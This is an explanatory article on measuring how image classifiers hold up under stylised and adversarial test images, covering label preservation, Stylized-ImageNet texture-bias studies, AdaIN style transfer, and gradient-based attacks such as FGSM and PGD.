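# Testing the robustness of trained vision models with stylised and adversarial images

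## What does it mean to shift a trained model's inputs at test time?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tennis ball" or "rose hip". An algorithm trains the model on a training set of labelled pictures by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Developers then run the model on a test set of pictures it did not train on and report its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 images commonly used for testing.

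High accuracy on such a test set supports only a narrow conclusion, because the test images come from much the same source as the training images. Images in real use often differ from the training images because dirt builds up on a camera, fog comes down, or a hospital buys a different scanner. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training images and that of the images a model receives in testing or in use. Evaluators can produce a shift on purpose to test how it affects a model. They take an existing test set, repaint its photographs in the style of a painting, add noise, or add a faint pattern computed to mislead the model, and then run the model again.

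### The set-up

The test uses a classifier f whose weights stay fixed, a set of test images x with labels y, and a procedure T that replaces each image x with T(x). Here x is the clean image, T(x) is its perturbed copy, and y is the clean label, which is correct for the clean image. The evaluator uses the same label for the copy, usually without anyone looking at the copy first.

Clean-label accuracy here means the share of images to which the model f gives the clean label y. On the clean images, this is the share for which f(x) = y, called clean accuracy. On the perturbed copies, it is the share for which f(T(x)) = y, called accuracy under shift, or robust accuracy when the perturbation is adversarial.

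In the security literature, "clean label" has an unrelated meaning. Shafahi and Huang (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe an attacker who adds altered but correctly labelled images to the training set to control the model's later behaviour. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, likewise defines clean-label poisoning as an attack by someone who controls training examples but not their labels. The tests described here do not change the training data.

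Keeping the model fixed during a test affects its score. In *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) tested a ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 corruptions (such as blur, noise and fog) at five severities to the same 50,000 images. The network labelled 39.2% of the corrupted images correctly. When it recomputed its internal normalisation statistics on those images, without labels, the figure rose to 50.7%. A good part of the lost accuracy therefore came from outdated normalisation statistics, which the network could have corrected during the test. A car's vision model could make this correction while driving for an hour through the same sandstorm, but a test of a fixed model does not allow it.

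### When the old label still applies

Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the frequency of each image x, p(x), changes between training and testing, but the probability that y is its correct label, p(y | x), stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a model that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The cartoons look different from the photographs, but a cartoon cat is still labelled a cat. Under concept shift, p(y | x) itself changes, so the correct label for a given image is different.

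A test with perturbed images is sound only if the perturbation T produces covariate shift and nothing more. Let c(x) be the label that a careful observer would give to image x, so the clean label is y = c(x). The evaluator wants to know whether the model f labels the perturbed image correctly, that is, whether f(T(x)) = c(T(x)), but actually checks whether f(T(x)) = c(x). The two checks are guaranteed to agree only when c(T(x)) = c(x), meaning that T has left the correct label unchanged.

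Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found that papers on adversarial examples used different comparisons without always distinguishing them. Some compared the model's output on the altered image with its output on the original, f(x), some with the original image's correct label, c(x), and some with the altered image's correct label, c(T(x)). Only a mismatch with c(T(x)) guarantees that the model has made a mistake. Comparing with c(x) is equivalent if images close to one another have the same correct label, an assumption Diochnos and colleagues call "truth proximity".

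Without the assumption that perturbation preserves the label, even a flawless classifier can score below 100%. A perturbed image is damaged if its clean label y no longer fits it (some papers, including *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), use the term "invalid" data). A flawless classifier gives a damaged image the label that now fits, and the evaluator marks this as an error because it differs from y. If a tenth of the perturbed images are damaged, the flawless classifier scores 90%.

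Researchers score predictions on perturbed images against the original images' labels mostly because those are the only labels available. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that an error rate against the perturbed images' own labels is typically not measurable, since nobody has labelled those images. Researchers therefore usually assume that T preserves labels. Theoretical work such as *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) stipulates this, treating an adversarial perturbation as a covariate shift with the labelling rule held fixed. The assumption is reasonable for mild procedures, since a slightly brighter photograph of a dog still shows a dog.

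The claim that T preserves labels is still empirical, and people can check it. *INFACT* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, had three annotators check 200 altered items for each type of supposedly label-preserving alteration. For misleading captions inserted into the video, the annotators judged 94.0% of the items still answerable, and their majority answer matched the original for 94.5% of those. The old label therefore clearly held for about 89% of the items, and errors on the other 11% are weak evidence about the model.

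### Fixed, optimised and natural shifts

Some procedures, such as adding noise or style transfer, change the images in a way that doesn't depend on the model being tested. Style transfer keeps the layout of a photograph but gives it the colours and textures of another picture. Stylized-ImageNet is a test set made this way. An evaluator can control the strength of the effect with a stylisation coefficient α, which ranges from 0 to 1 and sets how far the image's features move towards those of the style image. The same stylised images can be used to test any number of models.

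An adversarial perturbation depends on the model under test. An algorithm searches for a small change to the image that makes the model f give a wrong label, so two models are generally tested on different images. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed, measured by a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, while the ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 4/255 under ℓ∞ lets each value move by at most four of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest.

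Another option is to collect new photographs and leave them unaltered. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, draw the main distinction, between natural shifts, which use only unmodified images, and synthetic shifts, which come from modifying existing ones. Noise, style transfer and adversarial perturbation are therefore all synthetic. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, use a similar division, but they call synthetic shifts "artificial" and leave adversarial perturbations out of their study. The word "natural" can mislead a newcomer, because a sketch of a dog drawn by a person belongs to a natural shift, while a photograph of a dog that an algorithm has turned into a sketch belongs to a synthetic one.

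A deployed model will mostly encounter natural shifts, but one reason to test it on deliberately altered images is that natural test sets are expensive to build. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that synthetic corruptions often serve as a proxy for natural test sets.

The better reason to perturb existing images instead of collecting new ones is that the evaluator controls what changes. If accuracy falls on a newly collected set, the cause may be the lighting, the cameras, the backgrounds, the choice of objects or some mixture of these. When an evaluator blurs existing images by a known amount, any fall in accuracy is due to the blur, and the evaluator can increase the blur step by step and watch the accuracy change. The evaluator can also compare the model's answer on each perturbed image with its answer on the original, which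 isn't possible with a new photograph.

T generates the new image automatically but keeps the old label, which may no longer fit the image. Synthetic test sets are often used without anyone checking for this. Taori and colleagues concentrated on natural test sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed, so that an ideal classifier would show no substantial gap between the standard set and the shifted one.

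### Errors on visible and vanished objects

Evaluators perturb an image that the model classified correctly, then compare the new prediction with the clean image's label. If the two match, the prediction counts as correct. If they differ, the image counts as a flip. A flip is a genuine misclassification if a person can still see the original object, but if the perturbation has removed the object, the image is damaged and the model may even have correctly named what is now in the picture.

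*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) illustrates how close together these cases can lie. It shows two altered copies of an ImageNet photograph labelled "tennis ball". One change has an ℓ2 size of 24.3 and is nearly imperceptible. The other has a size of 23.2 and removes the ball, making "strawberry" the better label. If a model answers "strawberry" to both copies, it is wrong about the first and sensible about the second, but an evaluator who uses the original label records two errors. Limiting the size of the change would not have helped, since the larger change was the harmless one.

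A model may also keep giving the original label after the object is no longer in the image. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) uses the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for images whose correct class has changed while the model's output has not. Scoring against the original label counts these outputs as correct, so damaged images can raise a score as well as lower it.

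| | Object still visible | Object gone |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the clean label | Correct, scored as correct | Wrong, scored as correct |
| Model gives another label | Genuine misclassification, scored as an error | Damaged image, scored as an error |

*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) requires an adversarial perturbation to leave the true label unchanged, so a change that removes the object does not qualify. Robust accuracy, however, compares the model's output with the original image's label for every allowed perturbation. The paper concludes that robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness, and that demanding more stability than the images warrant can force a model to give wrong answers.

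Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model correctly labels 80 of 100 clean images but only 50 of their perturbed copies, and that it also mislabels the copy of every clean image it got wrong. Then 30 images flip from correct to incorrect. Accuracy under shift is 50% whether the object is still visible in all 30 perturbed copies, which would be a serious finding about the model, or in none of them, which would be a finding about T. In practice, some perturbed images are neither clearly intact nor clearly damaged, and observers hesitate or disagree about them.

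Routine practice does not separate these cases. *EasyRobust* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source toolkit of the same name that runs AutoAttack (a standard battery of adversarial attacks), ImageNet-C, Stylized-ImageNet and several natural test sets. It reports a dedicated error score for ImageNet-C and plain accuracy for everything else. One of its adversarially trained models, a Swin-B, has an accuracy of 75.05% on clean images and 47.42% under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. A change that faint seldom removes an object, so most of the drop of nearly 28 points probably comes from genuine misclassifications. There is much less reason to be confident of this with stylised images. Stylisation changes textures across the whole picture, and Feuer and colleagues remark that artificial test sets such as ImageNet-C and Stylized-ImageNet contain many images that people find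 extremely hard to classify.

Evaluators need evidence from outside the tested model to tell whether a perturbation has damaged the image or the model has made an error. They can ask people what they see, but this is slow and expensive. A cheaper method is to use a second model, called a reference model, in place of people to check whether the perturbed image still shows its label. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of text and image tasks, keeps a perturbed item only if two outside models both recover the answer without being given it. Evaluators can also run a retraining control, in which they train a model on perturbed images and test whether it learns to classify them. If it does, the images still contain enough information to separate the classes, though a person might not recognise the object from that information.

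## How does style transfer produce a shifted test set?

To repaint a test photograph, a style-transfer program has to measure a picture's layout (its content) separately from its look (its style). It takes both measurements from a neural network already trained to classify photographs.

### Content and style inside a network

A convolutional neural network (CNN) processes an image in layers. Each layer has many channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that measure how strongly a pattern appears at each place in the image. One channel may respond to diagonal edges and another to fur. Together, the activations are the image's features.

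The content of an image is the full map of these features, showing which patterns occur where. Its style is a summary of the same features without their locations. If short yellow strokes sit next to blue ones all over a painting, the summary records that the two patterns occur together, but not where.

Leon Gatys and colleagues, whose work started this line of research, used correlations between channels as the summary. For channels i and j of one layer they computed

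G_ij = Σ_k F_ik · F_jk

where F_ik is the activation of channel i at location k. The number G_ij is large when the two patterns tend to be strong in the same places. Because the sum runs over all locations, the table of these numbers, called the Gram matrix, keeps no record of where anything was.

Their algorithm then adjusts the pixels of a new image step by step to reduce two losses at once. The content loss is the distance between the new image's features and those of the photograph. The style loss is the difference between the new image's Gram matrices and those of the painting. The relative weight of the two losses controls how strongly the new image takes on the painting's style.

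The results are good, but the method is slow. Huang and Belongie (2017) note in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* that a single image can take minutes even on a modern graphics processor. At one minute per image, the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet would take one processor more than two years.

### AdaIN

Huang and Belongie replaced the step-by-step search with one pass through a network. The first layers of VGG-19, a standard image classifier, turn both the photograph and the painting into features. An operation called adaptive instance normalisation, or AdaIN, then changes the photograph's features one channel at a time:

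AdaIN(x, s) = σ(s) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(s)

Here x and s are the activations of the photograph and the painting in one channel, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each over all locations. Subtracting μ(x) and dividing by σ(x) removes the photograph's mean and spread. Multiplying by σ(s) and adding μ(s) gives the result the painting's mean and spread.

Suppose a channel has the values 1, 1, 3 and 3 at four locations in the photograph, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1. Suppose also that the same channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 in the painting. AdaIN changes the four values to 6, 6, 14 and 14. The channel now has the painting's mean and standard deviation, but the last two locations still have the higher values, which preserves the photograph's layout.

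A second network, the decoder, turns the altered features back into an image. Huang and Belongie trained it on roughly 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings. They penalised the decoder when the features of its output differed from those AdaIN had produced, and when the channel means and standard deviations of its output differed from the painting's in any of four layers. The system is nearly a thousand times faster than the method of Gatys and colleagues and accepts any painting, though in some examples its images look slightly worse.

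Since μ(s) and σ(s) are just numbers, an evaluator can move the features only part of the way towards them. The stylisation coefficient α controls how far. An attacker can also search for values of μ(s) and σ(s) that mislead a classifier. Neither loss contains a term for the object's label. Both methods preserve the features of a classification network, but neither checks whether a person could still name what the picture shows.

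### Stylized-ImageNet

The best-known test set of this kind comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used AdaIN at full strength (α = 1.0) to stylise every ImageNet training and validation image once, each with a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Because the painting is random, its texture does not predict the label.

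They then trained each network on one version of ImageNet and tested it on both. The table gives each network's top-5 accuracy, which is the percentage of images for which the right label is among its five highest-ranked classes.

| Network | Trained and tested on ImageNet | Trained on ImageNet, tested on stylised | Trained and tested on stylised | Trained on stylised, tested on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
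| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet-33 | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet-17 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
| BagNet-9 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The top-5 accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 falls from 92.9% to 16.4% when style transfer is applied to its test photographs. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) reports a top-1 accuracy of 7.7% for another ResNet-50. Scores this low could come from the model's own errors or from images damaged by the style transfer.

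The 79.0% in the third column largely rules out the second explanation and makes this experiment a retraining control. After training on stylised images, the same architecture put the right label in its top five for about four-fifths of stylised images it had not trained on. The paintings were random, so they could not have given away the labels. Most of the stylised images must therefore still contain enough information to narrow down the class, and damage to the images cannot account for most of the 76.5-point fall.

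The control doesn't rule out damage to some images. The retrained network still scores 13.9 points below the 92.9% it reaches on ordinary photographs, and that gap may come from ruined images, a harder task, or both. Top-5 scoring is also lenient, since a network that can make out only a small dog may list five breeds and be marked correct. And because the figure is an average, an evaluator can't use it to identify which images are damaged.

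Geirhos and colleagues present the 82.6% in the last column as evidence that features learned from stylised images carry over to photographs. But they began the stylised training from a network already trained on ordinary ImageNet, because this gave better results than starting afresh. This makes the 82.6% less impressive, since the network had already trained on photographs. It doesn't weaken the control, because the label information still had to be present in the stylised test images.

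The BagNet rows show what kind of information survives stylisation. A BagNet is a modified ResNet-50 that classifies an image from small square patches, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide, and cannot use the way distant patches are arranged. With 9-pixel patches it reaches 70.0% on ordinary ImageNet, so local textures such as fur and feathers are often enough to classify those images. On stylised images it reaches 10.0%, even after training on them. Local texture alone is therefore not enough to classify stylised images, and the ResNet-50 must be using structure spread over larger areas. There is no sharp boundary between texture and structure, since the BagNet with 33-pixel patches reaches 48.9%, and a patch of that size can hold an eye or part of a wheel.

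### Cat shape, elephant skin

The texture added to each image in Stylized-ImageNet belongs to no class. Geirhos and colleagues also built a smaller test with textures from the wrong class, such as elephant skin inside a cat's outline. If the network labels that image "elephant", it has classified the image by its texture.

The test set combines 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds with 48 photographs of textures, across 16 everyday categories. For man-made objects, the texture is a photograph of many of them together, such as a wall of bottles. The slower style transfer method of Gatys and colleagues blends objects with textures, producing five images for each pairing of categories and 1,280 in total. The analysis leaves out the 80 images that pair a category with its own texture.

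Ten people saw each image for a fraction of a second, followed by a flash of noise, and then clicked one of 16 icons. Their instructions were neutral and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score, usually called shape bias, is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

where N_shape counts the answers that match the shape and N_texture those that match the texture. People chose the shape in 95.9% of these decisions. ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%, VGG-16 in 17.2%, GoogLeNet in 31.2% and AlexNet in 42.9%. Even when the experimenters told a separate group to ignore the shapes and click on the texture, people still showed a substantial shape bias. A ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet reached 81%.

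Geirhos and colleagues kept a source photograph only if all four networks classified it correctly. This is sound because a network that cannot recognise a texture shown alone will not classify an image by that texture. But the filter also means that the test sets shapes only against textures these networks are known to recognise. It measures which cue the networks follow when both are strong, and ordinary photographs may rarely contain textures that strong.

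The filter also does not check the blended images, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a substantial fraction of them seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise. The shape-bias score does not reflect this difficulty, because it excludes every answer that matches neither cue. In Hermann and colleagues' measurements, a ResNet-50 gave the shape's label for 11.7% of the images, the texture's for 48.4%, and neither for the remaining 40%, yet its shape bias was calculated as 19.5% from the first two figures alone. As *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) points out, a model can score highly by following the shape on a few images and giving answers that match neither cue on the rest.

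Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested how clear the blended images are to people by asking 88 participants to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape and only 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. In one image shown in the paper, elephant skin almost completely hides a keyboard, so a network that answers "elephant" has hardly made a mistake.

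### Texture, or unfamiliar images?

Geirhos and colleagues attribute the poor scores on stylised images to CNNs classifying objects mainly by texture, which stylisation removes. Another explanation is that the networks were not trained on anything like a stylised photograph, so their features may fail in many ways, whichever cue they rely on. Geirhos and colleagues recognised this problem in their tests on silhouettes and line drawings. They created the images with conflicting cues partly to avoid it, because they considered the statistics of these images more natural.

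The stylised images may not be very natural. When Kim and colleagues allowed ImageNet-trained CNNs to predict any class, not just the classes in the test, the top prediction matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. For roughly three-quarters of the images, it matched neither. A pure texture bias would have produced far more texture predictions.

Hermann and colleagues' training experiments help separate the two explanations. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet photographs, none of them stylised, with random colour distortion, blur and noise, and with larger crops than usual. The strongest shape bias among these networks was 62.2%, up from 19.5% for the baseline, so most of that network's decisive answers followed the shape. Its top-5 accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet was only 28.4%, compared with 17.0% for the baseline and 79.0% for a network trained on stylised images. It should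 have done well if reliance on texture were the main reason for failure on that test set.

Unfamiliarity therefore explains much of the failure. The comparison is imperfect, because the network with 62.2% shape bias named the correct shape for only 38.3% of the blended images. The two explanations are also compatible, and the 16.4% reflects both. A network trained on photographs gets little practice with shapes whose textures are wrong, so it may never learn shape features that survive repainting. Recomputing the network's normalisation statistics on the stylised images, as Schneider and colleagues did for ImageNet-C, could separate the two causes further, since it adapts the network to new statistics without teaching it new shapes.

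Researchers also disagree about where the texture bias comes from. *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation* (Sawada, Iwata and Okuda, 2026) describes it as inherent in the convolutional architecture, but evidence from Hermann and colleagues points to the training data and how developers crop it. Standard training uses random crops that may cover as little as 8% of a picture and often cut off the object's outline. Training a ResNet-50 on central crops instead raised its shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%. Hermann and colleagues also trained CNNs on large letters composed of small copies of another letter. The networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, so nothing in the architecture prevents a CNN from learning shape.

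Relying on texture can also help on some tasks. Sawada and colleagues compared a standard CNN with a variant whose filters cover a wider area, which encourages it to use shape. They retrained only the final layer of each network for each task. The variant was more accurate than the standard CNN on sketches (57.6% against 54.5%) but less accurate on dog breeds (45.0% against 71.5%), presumably because breeds often differ more in coat than in outline.

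### Taking one cue away at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) present the strongest recent challenge to the texture account in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the test with conflicting cues favoured texture in networks and shape in people. The transferred textures included colour and pieces of outline, and they covered the background as well as the object, so the texture's class took up more of the picture. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure.

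*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) independently supports the point about backgrounds. It removed the texture from the background of the blended images but left the object's silhouette intact, and the models' shape-bias scores went up. Part of the score therefore depends on how much of the picture the texture fills.

Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 ordinary photographs, rather than making cues compete, and measured how much accuracy was left. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely keeps edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each photograph into tiles and shuffling them. Nine large tiles broke up the overall outline, and 36 small ones broke up the parts as well. Twenty people took the same test. The table gives some of the results, as the percentage of accuracy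 on the original photographs that each observer retained.

| Observer | Texture smoothed | 9 tiles shuffled | 36 tiles shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 92.5 | 94.9 | 64.7 |
| ViT, a vision transformer | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 |
| CLIP ViT | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

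The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away the texture and almost three-quarters when the small tiles moved. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend chiefly on local shape, meaning the contours of parts such as ears or wheels. They also found that networks for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour.

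The comparison is fair only if smoothing and shuffling do equal harm, and they may not. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They used hand-made image features, rather than a trained network, to estimate how much each alteration reduces the differences between categories, and compared accuracy only where the reductions were about equal. All five CNNs they tested then lost more accuracy from blurring, which weakens texture, than from warping the image, which distorts shape. Jiang and colleagues take this as support for the older view that CNNs rely more on texture.

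Jiang and colleagues changed the alterations as well as the method of comparison, which makes the reversal less decisive than it looks. They replaced tile shuffling, which creates false edges where tiles meet, with a smooth distortion. To suppress texture, they used Gaussian blur, which Burgert and colleagues had measured as destroying more edge structure than the bilateral filter. At Jiang and colleagues' example settings, before any matching for equal harm, the five CNNs already retained less accuracy under blur than under distortion (68.3% against 72.3% on average). At least part of the disagreement between the two studies must therefore come from the choice of alterations.

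Kim and colleagues used a third method, showing networks shape and texture in separate images. Their set has 6,000 images in 20 classes, ten that people recognise mainly by shape (such as hourglass) and ten mainly by texture (such as strawberry). They scored a network by how highly it ranked the right label among all its classes. A ResNet-50 had almost no bias towards either cue on this set, with a texture score of 0.49 where 0.5 is neutral, compared with 0.77 on the older blended images. The result agrees with Burgert and colleagues, but the classes were chosen because one cue is enough to identify them. The test therefore shows how well a network can use each cue alone, which may differ from how it uses them in an ordinary photograph.

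Much of the disagreement is about where texture ends and shape begins. Burgert and colleagues count an ear's contour as local shape. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout, so they count a wall of bottles as texture even though it is full of contours. The experimental results agree more than the papers' titles suggest. CNNs with basic training depend on small-scale detail much more than people do, whether that detail is called texture or local shape, and full-strength stylisation destroys much of it. A low score on stylised images is therefore good evidence that a model depends on small-scale detail, but weak evidence that this detail is surface texture.

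### Newer models

A vision transformer, or ViT, divides an image into patches and can combine information from any two of them in every layer, which might help it use overall shape. A CNN builds up from neighbouring pixels. In Burgert and colleagues' table, the plain ViT does about as well as a ResNet-50 with modern training, so much of transformers' apparent advantage over older CNNs may come from better training. But in Jiang and colleagues' tests, five transformers retained 83.6% of their accuracy under blur and 84.2% under distortion, compared with 68.3% and 72.3% for five CNNs. Training methods differed between the models, so it is hard to attribute this gap to architecture alone.

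CLIP-type models learn from images paired with captions. In Burgert and colleagues' test, the CLIP model came closest to people, keeping 75.8% of its accuracy when images were split into 36 shuffled tiles, while people kept 76.3%. Kim and colleagues tested three OpenCLIP models on the older blended images, which were made by style transfer, and only one showed a significant preference between shape and texture. On their own set of separate cues, all three significantly favoured shape. Few people could agree on the textures in the blended images, so the weak result there may be due more to the images than to the models.

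*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested classifiers on a stylised version of TinyImageNet, a smaller relative of ImageNet, at three values of α, and on images with conflicting cues. On the conflicting images, standard models mostly followed texture, but training with language guidance again shifted models markedly towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) reports that generative models, which learn to model images as well as label them, lean further towards shape than traditional CNNs do. It also found large differences between object categories, which a single average can hide. Papers average over categories in different ways, so their shape-bias scores are not always directly comparable. For example, *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), which proposes a training method modelled on human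 visual development, usually reports the median.

Models that handle both pictures and text do more than choose a label, so evaluators have to test them on other tasks. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested 12 such models, now several generations old, on images altered in 17 ways, including stylisation, each at five strengths. Every model was worse at matching pictures with captions when the pictures were altered. CLIP without task-specific training declined least overall, and zoom blur generally did more harm than stylisation.

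*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested whether leading vision-language models could recognise shapes and textures taken from real photographs and placed in artificial scenes, without using style transfer. The models performed well below people. They did much better on shapes of familiar kinds of object than on abstract shapes, while people were almost perfect on both. Stylized-ImageNet cannot reveal this weakness, because every image in it was made from a photograph of something with a familiar name.

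## How does an adversarial attack produce a shifted test set?

An adversarial attack, unlike style transfer, uses the classifier under test, so attacking every image in a test set produces a shifted set made for that model.

### The problem an attack solves

For an image x with clean label y, the attack searches for a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the pixel values:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

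Here f gives the model's scores for all the classes, and the loss L measures how badly those scores fit the label y. L is usually cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the model assigns to y. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The attack also keeps every pixel value within the normal range, usually 0 to 1.

Although the evaluator is looking for wrong labels, the algorithm follows the loss, which rises gradually. The predicted label changes only when another class scores higher than y, so until then it doesn't indicate which way to change the image.

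*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) defines a perturbation as successful if it stays within the allowed set and the model's top class is no longer y. Researchers choose the customary values of ε so that y should still be the correct label for every image in that set.

*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes a related problem with no limit ε on the size of δ, in which the attack looks for the smallest δ that changes the model's label. The size of that δ is the image's distance from the decision boundary, the border between regions of images that the model labels differently. An evaluator can compare this distance with any ε afterwards.

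### Why an attack differs from noise

A very simple classifier shows how small changes can have a large effect. Suppose it computes one score, s = Σ w_i x_i, from the inputs x_i, and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The images are in the format of CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 inputs. Let every weight w_i be either 0.01 or −0.01, and let ε = 8/255 under the ℓ∞ norm, so that each input can move by up to about 0.031.

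A perturbation changes the score by Σ w_i δ_i. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker moves every input by the full ε in the direction opposite to the sign of its weight. All 3,072 small effects then add up:

ε · Σ|w_i| = 0.0314 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

If the signs of the changes are random, most of the effects cancel. The typical size of what remains, its standard deviation, is

ε · √(Σ w_i²) = 0.0314 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017

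The attack and the random signs change every input by the same amount, but the attack moves the score about 55 times as far. If a cat photograph has a score of 0.5, the attack can change the answer to "dog" with a budget of just over 4/255. For random signs to do the same at ε = 8/255, their effect would have to be 29 times its typical size, which will practically never happen. A typical set of random signs would shift the score by 0.5 only if each input moved by about 0.9 of the whole range from dark to bright, which would leave little of the photograph.

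In a linear model whose weights are equal in size, the ratio between the effect of an adversarial perturbation and that of random noise of the same size is typically the square root of the number of inputs. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels, the ratio is about 388. Neural networks are not linear, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a similar pattern. Most networks' predictions stay the same until random noise becomes very strong, yet a small adversarial perturbation can change the prediction for virtually every image they classify correctly, because the decision boundary is far from the image in most directions but very close in a few.

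High accuracy on noisy images is poor evidence of high robust accuracy, because adding noise produces a typical change of a given size, while an adversarial attack searches for the worst change of that size.

### From one step to many

To find the worst direction for a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss, ∇L, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses only the sign of each entry:

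x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

The program moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss, then clips any value that has left the valid range. For the linear classifier above, this single step is the best possible attack.

A network's gradient changes as the image changes, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway through a large step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes the gradient again after each one. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, give the rule as

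x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(f(x_t), y)))

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget. The attack can start from the clean image, as it does in their version, or from a random point within the budget. Many evaluators run it from several random starting points and keep any perturbation that works.

Under the ℓ∞ norm, projection clips each pixel value to within ε of its clean value. Suppose a pixel value is 0.500 in the clean image, with ε = 8/255 and a step size of α = 2/255. Four upward steps bring it to 0.531, the top of its allowed range, and clipping cancels a fifth step upward. If the gradient then changes sign, the next step moves the value down.

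The step size affects how much of the budget ε an attack can use. A common choice is ε/T, where T is the number of steps. An attack that starts from the clean image then never exceeds the budget, but a pixel value can change by the full ε only if every step moves it in the same direction. With ten steps, one step in the opposite direction leaves the total change at 0.8ε.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with ε = 16/255. One gradient-sign step made the network mislabel 49.2% of the images. Ten steps with the same ε raised this to 99.6%. An evaluator who had used only the one-step attack would have estimated the network's robust accuracy at about 51%, when it was close to zero.

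### An attack gives only an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model labels correctly under every perturbation in the budget. One successful attack is enough to exclude an image from that share, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is.

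Croce and colleagues note that computing a model's exact robust accuracy is generally intractable, and is NP-hard under the usual norms even for single-layer networks. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that, for some images, no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer. This bound is often far below the true robust accuracy, especially for models trained without certification in mind.

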